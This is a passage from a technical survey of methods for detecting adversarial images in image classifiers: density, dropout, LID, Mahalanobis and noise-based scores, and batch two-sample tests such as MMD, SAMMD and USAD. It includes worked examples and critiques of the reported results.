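On CIFAR-10, where the border pixels are part of the picture, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. The size of the perturbations may explain much of the disagreement. A fast-gradient step of 10/255, as Hendrycks and Gimpel used, moves a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2.17 in $L_2$. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of only 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about a thirteenth as much. A perturbation that small may be indistinguishable from the natural variation of the late components, and an attacker who knows about the score can leave those components unchanged.

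### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, moved the measurement from the pixels to the activations. They assumed that natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial perturbations push an image off it. A network's late layers tend to lay this region out more simply than the pixels do. If the classifier assigns an image to class $t$, its activations $\phi(x)$ in the last hidden layer should therefore lie near those of the training images $X_t$ of that class. The kernel density score measures how near:

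$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, one at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. A low total suggests that the input is adversarial. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's widely read paper omits the minus sign. Without it, the image at distance $3\sigma$ would add about 8,100, and the density would be highest for images that resemble no natural image.

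The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far each training image's influence reaches. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training images, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs them together. Feinman and colleagues note that one can choose $\sigma$ without adversarial examples, by maximizing the likelihood of the natural training data. They followed a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method and found that the density under the correct class fell step by step while the density under the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the point where the predicted class changed.

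The wrong class's density rises because the attack moves the image towards natural images of that class. If the image ends up very close to them, the score cannot detect the attack. For such cases, Feinman and colleagues added a score that does not depend on distance.

### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen nodes of a network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, all nodes are active once training is over. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on and ran each image through the network $T = 50$ times, which gives 50 slightly different sets of class scores $F_1(x), \dots, F_T(x)$. The score measures how much they disagree:

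$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|F_i(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}F_i(x)\right\|^2.$$

With two runs and two classes, suppose the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a squared length of 1, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared length of 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both outputs are (1, 0), the score is 1 − 1 = 0. It is also 0 if both are (0.5, 0.5), because the network is undecided in the same way each time. The score therefore measures how much the output changes between runs rather than low confidence. It is meant to detect adversarial images because they often lie near a boundary between classes, where small changes to the network can alter the answer.

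In Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of fast-gradient and JSMA images with less than 1% false positives. This threshold is strict, because if just one of their 30 runs switched from full confidence in one class to full confidence in another, the score would be 0.064, more than three times the threshold.

The method works only for networks with dropout layers. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, describes this as a severe limitation because newer networks often use other techniques, such as batch normalisation, instead of dropout.

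Feinman and colleagues' tests of two versions of the basic iterative method show why they wanted both scores. One version stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, and the other continues for a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-10, dropout disagreement was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of images from the early-stopping version, but in only 4.0% from the longer one. The longer attack apparently pushes images so far past the boundary that dropout no longer changes the answer. It also moves them far from natural activations, and their density fell in 98.8% of cases.

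Either score can work alone with a threshold. Feinman and colleagues combined the two by logistic regression, fitted on adversarial copies of the training images made with the same attacks used for testing. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, fast-gradient images were the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 72.2%. The non-adversarial images included some with random noise of the same size as the perturbations, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising noise. Feinman and colleagues call the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", but that description fits the two separate scores better than the fitted combination.

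The density score also depends heavily on the attack. For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that the adversarial image had a lower density than the original in 92.4% of cases, whereas Carlini and Wagner found a higher density in 80%. Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version of the attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, and their images moved by an average of 2.70 in $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner searched for the nearest adversarial image in $L_2$. Attacks designed with the detector in mind later evaded both the density and dropout scores. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the attack on the dropout score optimised its average success over many random versions of the network.

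### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have the same density around them even when their neighbours are arranged differently. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal and an adversarial point that have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. However, the number of neighbours grows faster with distance around the adversarial point. This rate of growth can be expressed as a dimension. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, which gives a dimension of $\ln 4 / \ln 2 = 2$. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, which gives 3. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this calculation to the data around a single point. In the example, LID is about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial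 one.

Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest natural images:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.44. With distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. A high value means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expect this for adversarial images because an attack can change every pixel freely, whereas natural images vary in only a few directions. The perturbed image then lies just outside the manifold of natural images, with neighbours from several parts of it.

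To save computation, they compare each image with only 100 natural images and use the 20 or 30 nearest. They repeat the calculation at every layer, which gives 26 numbers for their CIFAR-10 network. Only the late layers separated adversarial from natural images well, and the final softmax layer separated them best. They combine the numbers from all layers with a logistic regression fitted on adversarial, natural and noisy images. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 82.4% for the fast gradient sign method. The combination of density and dropout scored 93.8% and 70.4% on the same attacks.

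Ma and colleagues also fitted detectors on fast-gradient images alone and tested them on other attacks. The LID detector still had an AUC of 93.3% on Carlini-Wagner images. On the long version of the basic iterative method, the dropout detector had an AUC of 97.3% when it was fitted on that attack, but only 2.65% when it was fitted on fast-gradient images. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the ranking had been reversed. Fast-gradient images are mostly more uncertain than natural ones, so the regression gave higher scores to uncertain images, but the long attack makes images less uncertain. Even when a detector uses a single score, the adversarial examples it is fitted on can therefore determine whether it flags high or low values.

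*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network and transferred to the one under attack. An attacker can use such images without knowing about the detector, and often must use them if the target network is secret.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

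Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare an image with the average of each class instead of with individual training images. They compute the mean activations $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how activations vary around their class mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

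$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $f(x)$ are the image's activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation by what is normal in its direction. Take two features with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$, which corresponds to standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$, because the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

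The score assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that, with such distributions, the probability of each class given the activations has the same form as the output of a softmax classifier. The argument is suggestive but not proof, because activations with other distributions can give the same class probabilities. As further support, they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

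*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaces the class means with a single distribution for all natural images and finds that this version detects adversarial examples just as well as the original, which casts doubt on whether the classes matter. The score may therefore work for much the same reason that Hendrycks and Gimpel gave for theirs. A squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of squared whitened coefficients, so a deviation of a given size adds most to the score in directions where natural activations hardly vary.

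Lee and colleagues improved this score by first shifting the image slightly toward the nearest class, which widens the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They also compute the score at several layers and weight the layers by logistic regression. They tested both changes on a simpler task, detecting photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 network. At a 5% false positive rate, the plain score flagged 54.5% of the photographs. Adding the shift raised this to 92.3%, and combining layers as well raised it to 96.4%.

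For adversarial images, they compared the full method with LID and with a combination of kernel density and the network's highest class score. The table gives AUCs in percent for a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The upper half is for methods fitted and tested on the same attack, and the lower half is for methods fitted only on fast-gradient images.

| Score | Fitted on | Fast gradient | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
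|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Same attack | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 |
| LID | Same attack | 99.7 | 96.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| Kernel density | Fast gradient | 83.5 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| LID | Fast gradient | 99.7 | 95.4 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | Fast gradient | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |

Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUC in every column, but DeepFool images are hard to detect without examples of them. The paper's introduction gives the 95.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack as a detection rate at 5% false positives, but the results give it as an AUC. The detection rate was probably lower, since an AUC of 95.5% in one of the tests with house numbers corresponded to a detection rate of 75.8% at 5% false positives.

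The LID results also differ sharply from those of Ma and colleagues on the same image set. Ma and colleagues reported AUCs of 98.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 82.4% for the fast gradient sign method, while Lee and colleagues reported 82.2% and 99.7%, so the order of difficulty is reversed. Ma and colleagues used a 12-layer network with 84.6% accuracy, and the attack settings probably differed as well. An AUC from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how well the same score will work on another network.

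### Simplifying the input

Other methods treat the classifier as a black box and look at how its output changes when the input does. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, removes detail that the classifier should not need. Aldahdooh and colleagues list three ways to do so: using fewer levels of brightness or colour, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and averaging similar patches from different parts of the image. If the class scores for the original and the simplified image differ too much, the detector flags the input. Using the sum of absolute differences as the distance and keeping the largest value over several simplifications $q_j$, one can write the score as

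$$s(x) = \max_j \|F(x) - F(q_j(x))\|_1.$$

The assumption is that simplifying the image destroys the perturbation but leaves the content intact. The designer needs only natural images to set the threshold.

MNIST suits this assumption. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes a perturbation of 0.3 from a purely black and white digit, because 0.3 returns to 0 and 0.7 returns to 1. Colour photographs are harder. With 16 levels per colour, neighbouring levels are about 0.067 apart. If the original values are spread evenly, a perturbation of 8/255 pushes almost half of them across a rounding boundary, and each of these moves by a full level, more than twice the original change. Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that a badly designed squeezer can enlarge the perturbation in this way. In their rough grading of published results, feature squeezing detects 80–89% of adversarial images on MNIST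 but only 50–69% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A later variant by Liang and colleagues simplifies each image by an amount that depends on its entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. The method flags the input if simplifying it changes the predicted class.

### Adding noise

Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019 to add random noise and observe how the logits shift relative to one another. If the classifier assigns the image to class $y$, one computes for every other class $k$

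$$g_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z_k(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[Z_k(x) - Z_y(x)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ is the average over many samples of it. A positive value means that noise helps class $k$ gain on the predicted class. The method subtracts the mean of $g_k$ for natural images of class $y$, divides by the standard deviation and flags the input if the result is too high for any $k$.

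Suppose that the network classifies a perturbed image of a cat as a dog, with logits of 8 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", and that adding noise changes the average logits to 6 and 8. Then $g_{\text{cat}} = (8-6)-(7-8) = 3$. If natural images classified as dogs have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this image's score is five standard deviations above the mean. The assumption is that the classification of an adversarial image is unusually fragile and that noise tends to push the image back towards its true class. It is important to compare the score with those of natural images of the same predicted class because noise may make even ordinary dogs look slightly more like cats.

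A similar method in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) makes several copies of the image, altering each only along the image's least significant principal components, where a change should not affect what a person sees. It raises an alarm if any copy receives a different label from the original. Using more copies increases the chance of catching an attack, but also of raising a false alarm. If each copy of a natural image had an independent 1% chance of changing its label, ten copies would produce false alarms for 9.6% of natural images.

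### Setting the threshold on natural data

For a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 natural images, the designer sets the threshold just below the 100th highest score. For scores such as kernel density, where low values are suspicious, the designer sets it just above the 100th lowest. This works for any distribution of scores, so the false positive rate does not depend on whether the activations are Gaussian.

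The images used to set the threshold must be different from those used to build the score. In the kernel density formula, a training image is at distance zero from itself, so it adds 1 to its own density. A threshold set on training images would therefore flag too many new clean images. Using more images also makes the threshold more accurate. With 10,000, the actual false positive rate will usually lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 500, the threshold depends on the five highest scores, and the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. Separate thresholds for each class, which some methods use, therefore require a lot of data.

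The false positive rate at a fixed threshold changes when the natural data change. In the two-feature example, if natural inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the share whose squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds $\tau$ is $e^{-\tau/2}$. A 1% false positive rate therefore requires $\tau = 2\ln 100 \approx 9.21$, and the detector would accept the point (2, 0), which scores 1, and flag (0, 2), which scores 16. If a new camera doubled the variance of both features, the share above the same threshold would rise to $e^{-\tau/4}$, or 10%, and the detector would raise ten times as many false alarms. If the variance halved instead, the false positive rate would fall to 0.01%, and the operator might not notice that the detector had become less sensitive to attacks.

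An operator looking for attacks would get false alarms from a detector that also flags unfamiliar images, though Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage. At a threshold meant to reject 5% of natural images, their detector rejected 96.4% of the untampered house-number photographs. Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues reduced this problem for noise by including noisy images among those the detector should accept, but natural data can change in many other ways.

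### Inconsistency between layers

Most of the scores above are computed from each layer's activations separately. An attack might also disturb how activations in one layer relate to those in the next. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a 2019 detector called NIC (neural-network invariant checking) that tests for this. For each layer, NIC learns which values are normal and which patterns of active neurons normally follow in the next layer. It is trained only on natural images, using one-class classification, which draws a boundary around a single kind of data. Aldahdooh and colleagues grade its published detection rate at 90% or more on MNIST and ImageNet and 80–89% on CIFAR-10. Carrara and colleagues recorded how an image's activations move from layer to layer relative to dense regions of natural activations, and trained a classifier on these paths for both natural and adversarial images.

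*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) assumes that an attack changes the activations strongly at a few layers and much less at the others. Its method detects about 85% of fast-gradient images at a 5% false positive rate. This result is hard to compare with the 99.9% AUC that Lee and colleagues reported for Mahalanobis distance in 2018, because they fitted their layer weights on fast-gradient images and the two tests used different networks.

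Mahalanobis distance is still in use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, apply it to adversarial examples, machine-written text, false statements by language models and watermarks. They criticise the original method for using the same covariance for all classes and for estimating it in a way that a few bad reference examples can distort. For example, if 1% of the reference values of a feature lie 20 standard deviations from the mean, half on each side, the estimated variance rises from 1 to about 5. A point four standard deviations from the mean then has a squared distance of about 3.2 instead of 16.

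Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and covariance from the subset of reference examples that lie closest together, typically half to three quarters of them. A second version discards individual feature values instead of whole examples. They also let the covariance differ between classes, which requires more data. The residual network that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features in its last hidden layer, but CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10, has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first reducing the number of features with a random projection and by forcing the estimated matrix to be invertible. They make the final decision with a classifier trained on the distances of both normal and abnormal examples, so their detector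 also needs adversarial examples for fitting.

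## Testing whether a batch of inputs has shifted

The scores in the previous section each apply to a single input, while a two-sample test compares a whole batch with a set of natural images. Grosse and colleagues, who also proposed the classifier with an extra class, introduced such a test for adversarial examples and argued that in principle no attack could evade it.

### The argument from misclassification

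The argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier learns from a finite set of examples, so what it learns about a class only approximates the real distribution of that class.
2. The adversarial examples of a class, whatever the attack, form a distribution of their own.
3. This distribution differs from the one the classifier learned, because otherwise the classifier would label the adversarial examples correctly.
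4. A consistent test detects any difference between two distributions once the samples are large enough, so it will detect adversarial examples.

Grosse and colleagues added a hypothesis that only experiments could settle, namely that a limited number of inputs is enough.

The third step has a gap because it concerns the distribution that the classifier learned, while the test compares suspicious inputs with training images, which come from the real distribution. A misclassified input can still come from the real distribution, since classifiers get some natural images wrong.

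One can repair the step by considering the set $M$ of inputs that the classifier mislabels. If the classifier mislabels 1% of natural images, $M$ contains 1% of the natural distribution but, under the strict definition of an adversarial example, all of the adversarial distribution, so the two distributions must differ greatly. The contrast is weaker for a poor classifier. In the experiments, a decision tree for MNIST digits labelled only 67.4% of natural images correctly, so about a third of natural digits lie in its $M$.

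Even a large difference can be hard to detect, because checking whether an image belongs to $M$ requires its correct label. Without labels, the test has to rely on differences in the pixels or activations, and the argument does not establish how large those are. The fourth step has a similar weakness. Consistency only describes the test's behavior as the sample size grows without limit, so it does not determine how many samples are needed to detect a particular attack. An attacker can increase that number by making smaller perturbations.

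### How a two-sample test works

The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the sets differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the detector raises an alarm. A p-value above that level does not prove that the distributions are equal, because the sets may be too small to reveal a difference.

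The significance level is the false positive rate for batches. Test power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ, is the true positive rate.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Any function of an image, such as its average brightness, has a mean over each set, and the MMD is the largest gap between the two means over a broad family of smooth functions. A kernel $k(a,b)$, which measures how similar two inputs are, defines the family and makes the maximum easy to compute:

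$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The formula adds the average similarities within the two distributions and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

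For the sets {0, 1} and {1, 2} with $\sigma = 1$, the kernel equals 1 for two equal numbers, 0.607 at a distance of 1 and 0.135 at a distance of 2. Within each set, the average over all four ordered pairs, including each number paired with itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. Between the sets, it is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432.

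This is the biased estimate, which is inflated because pairing each number with itself always contributes a similarity of 1. Without those pairs, the estimate falls to 0.039. To interpret either figure, we need to know which values arise by chance.

A permutation test makes that comparison. If the null hypothesis is true, it does not matter which input belongs to which set. The test therefore pools all the inputs, then splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, usually thousands of times. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

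The four numbers in the example can be split into two pairs in six ways. Four of these splits put one 1 with the 0 and the other 1 with the 2, which again gives 0.432. The other two put the 0 with the 2 and the two 1s together, which gives 0.355. The p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, so the test gives no evidence of a difference.

A permutation test comparing two sets of equal size needs at least four inputs in each set to detect a shift at the 0.05 level. With two in each set, even {0, 1} against {100, 101} gives a p-value of 0.33, because swapping the sets leaves the statistic unchanged, so at least two of the six possible splits reach the observed value. With three inputs in each set, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and with four it is 2/70, or 0.029.

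Energy distance is a related statistic that uses plain distances and has no bandwidth $\sigma$ to choose:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|x-x'\| - \mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|.$$

In the example, the test statistic equals 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. All six splits give the same value, so the p-value is 1.

### How many inputs are enough

Grosse and colleagues first measured both statistics between natural and altered MNIST digits, in sets of 1,000. The scale of their energy distances is unclear, so each value is best compared with the first row.

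| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Fast gradient, budget 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| Fast gradient, budget 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurring | 1.021 | 128.5 |

They then tested sets containing only adversarial inputs, using the biased MMD estimate, a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs and 10,000 resamplings. They ran the test 200 times for each sample size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis. On natural data, about 95% of runs accepted the null hypothesis at every sample size, as expected at a significance level of 0.05. The next table gives the number of adversarial inputs needed for confident detection. The third attack targets a support vector machine,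 which separates classes with straight boundaries.

| Data | Fast gradient | JSMA | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Over 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Medical data | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

Some of these successes involved perturbations that were easy to detect. The Android features are all 0 or 1, but the fast gradient sign method and the support vector machine attack produce values in between, so a simple format check would catch them. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.275, enough to move an image by up to 7.7 in $L_2$ distance.

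The test did not detect the attack on decision trees, even with 500 inputs that the attack had made the tree misclassify. This attack changes about one pixel per digit, and the MMD between attacked and natural digits was no higher than between two natural sets. A difference that must exist in theory can therefore be far too small to detect in practice.

Grosse and colleagues tried to reduce the number of inputs the test requires by comparing inputs with one class at a time. For fast-gradient attacks on Android apps, this cut the number from 50 to 10. In their table of MNIST results for decision trees, the test succeeds with 50 inputs when they are compared with their original class, but fails when they are compared with the class the tree predicted. The accompanying text gives the reverse. If the table is right, the successful version is of little practical use, because a defender sees only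 the predicted class.

Even a successful test does not identify the altered inputs, because its p-value describes the batch as a whole. One can shrink the batch to a single input $y$, but the biased estimate then becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = c + 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x_i, y),$$

where $c$ depends only on the $n$ natural images. The sum is a kernel density score like the one in the previous section, so the test loses the advantage of pooling evidence. Grosse and colleagues tried a single-input test and several simple outlier tests, but many of them coped poorly with so many input dimensions. They introduced the extra class to judge individual inputs.

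Carlini and Wagner repeated the batch test with their own, stronger attack. The test correctly accepted natural images, but it also accepted batches of 100 adversarial images on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 (the entire test set). They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

The small size of the perturbations probably explains much of this. If every image moves by at most $\delta$ in $L_2$, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed $\delta/\sigma$. Designers often set $\sigma$ near the typical distance between two images. For CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2, that distance is about 11. The Carlini-Wagner attack moved images by only 0.169 on average, so the squared MMD could be at most about 0.00024. Chance fluctuations in the estimate shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, which suggests the test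 would need thousands of images even at this upper limit. The true value is probably much lower, because perturbations of different images point in different directions and partly cancel.

### A kernel built on the network's features

Carlini and Wagner state the rejection rule backwards in their paper, rejecting the null hypothesis when the observed MMD is smaller than the shuffled one. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the correct rule and also found that the test failed, which reduces the doubt this error could cast on the original result. They attributed the failure to how both earlier groups had used the MMD, and changed the kernel, how its parameters are chosen and how the p-value is calculated.

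A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all differences between images alike, whether or not they matter to the classifier. Gao and colleagues replaced it with

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\lambda)\,s(x,y) + \lambda\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves and $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the activations just before the classifier's output layer. Two images count as very similar only if both their pixels and their activations are close. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps some weight on the pixels alone, so that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions. They call the result semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD. The network stays fixed, and fitting the kernel means choosing only $\lambda$ and the two bandwidths.

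They choose these three numbers to maximise test power. For large samples, leaving out a constant for dependence between inputs, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $r$ is the rejection threshold and $\sigma_1$ measures how much the estimate varies when the distributions differ. The first term grows with $n$ and the second shrinks, so the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma_1$. A kernel that doubles the MMD² but triples its variability makes the test worse. If the ratio is 0.1 and one ignores the second term, the power is 84% with 100 inputs and 98% with 400.

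The kernel has to be fitted and tested on separate data, because a kernel chosen to separate two particular sets will separate them even if they differ only by chance. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted the kernel on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images and ran the test on further sets of 500. The method requires no knowledge of the attack, but this setup needs about 1,000 suspicious inputs.

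Their third change concerns dependence between inputs. The permutation test assumes that inputs are independent, and this assumption fails if, for example, an attacker makes several adversarial images from one original. The batch then effectively contains fewer separate images than the test assumes, so the false alarm rate can exceed the chosen 5%. Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary MMD test raised too many false alarms on sets with four adversarial versions of each image, and on sets made from the classifier's own training images.

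The wild bootstrap is meant to correct this. Instead of shuffling the inputs, it multiplies their contributions to the statistic by random weights

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\eta_t,$$

where each $\eta_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring weights have a correlation of $e^{-1/l}$, so a larger $l$ allows for dependence over longer stretches of the sequence. Gao and colleagues chose the $l$ that brought the false alarm rate on natural images closest to 5%. The chosen value was 0.2, which gives a correlation of $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%. The weights were therefore almost independent, and it is doubtful how much dependence between inputs they could capture.

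The direct evidence of dependence is also weak. A dependence score was about 2% higher than for natural images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 13–14% higher at 20/255. The score rose by almost the same amount in both kinds of set, so the increase may partly reflect the size of the perturbations rather than dependence.

SAMMD had the highest power of all valid tests against six attacks on CIFAR-10, and its false alarm rate was 5.3% on house numbers and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also worked when its activations came from a different network than the one under attack. MMD tests built on local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis features raised far too many false alarms on natural images. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation. But a permutation test on independent natural images should keep its false alarm rate whatever features it uses,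 so the cause may be how the researchers computed the features for the two sets.

These results only partly address the objection. The new kernel clearly beats the old one at the budgets tested, which ranged from 6/255 to 20/255. But even the smallest budget allows a CIFAR-10 image to move by up to 1.30 in $L_2$, almost eight times the average for the attack that had defeated the earlier test, so the experiments don't show whether the new kernel detects much smaller perturbations.

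Gao and colleagues also tested SAMMD against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker can target only a version with fixed parameters, because the defender refits the kernel to each new batch. Attacking that version and the classifier together did not defeat SAMMD, and only 61.34% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. Their argument that the attacker is limited to fixed parameters is not conclusive, since an attacker could fit the kernel to their own batch and adjust the images based on the result.

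### Statistics designed for adversarial inputs

In 2023, Shuhai Zhang and colleagues combined the MMD with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Such a model estimates the score of an image, the direction in which small changes would make it more probable. The expected perturbation score averages this over many noise levels:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big],$$

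where $p_t$ is the distribution of natural images after adding noise of level $t$. One level may miss a perturbation that another reveals. The detector then uses the MMD to compare the score of one input with those of natural images. It can therefore judge single inputs, but its kernel works on a more informative quantity than the pixels.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, objected that the method does not explicitly control false alarms and is vulnerable to attacks that themselves use diffusion models. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the MMD values of natural and adversarial batches overlapped considerably, even though the activations of the adversarial batches were clearly more spread out. They kept the batch test but replaced the MMD with two statistics, one for this spread and another for how the activations respond to noise.

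Variance discrepancy measures the spread. With a Gaussian kernel $k$ on the activations $f(x)$, the spread of a distribution is one minus the average similarity of two independent inputs:

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(f(x), f(x'))\big].$$

The statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets, so it detects a change in spread but not a pure shift in location. If the numbers in the earlier example were activations, {0, 1} and {1, 2} would each have a spread of 0.393, and the statistic would be zero although the sets differ. For {0, 2} and {1, 1}, the spreads are 0.865 and 0, and the statistic is 0.748.

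The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how the activations react to noise. For each input, Zhou and colleagues add Gaussian noise 200 times and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting activations. They then compute the MMD between the matrices of the two sets. Like Roth and colleagues with their noise-based score, they assume that noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones.

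The full method, USAD, combines the two statistics into $T = t^\top \Sigma^{-1} t$, where $t$ is the vector of the two statistics and $\Sigma$ is their covariance on natural data. A permutation test sets the threshold, which keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for natural batches drawn from the same distribution as the reference set.

The table gives test power for batches made up entirely of CIFAR-10 images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attacker also tries to lower the test statistic.

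| Statistic and attack | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, PGD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Variance, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance, adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance, PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Covariance, adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

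The variance statistic already detects every batch of ten under ordinary PGD, so the covariance statistic adds nothing there. The covariance statistic helps against an attacker who suppresses the spread. Under adaptive attack, the combined test did much better than either statistic alone, perhaps because the attacker has to lower both at once. The combined statistic may also be harder to optimise, a difficulty that a better attack might overcome.

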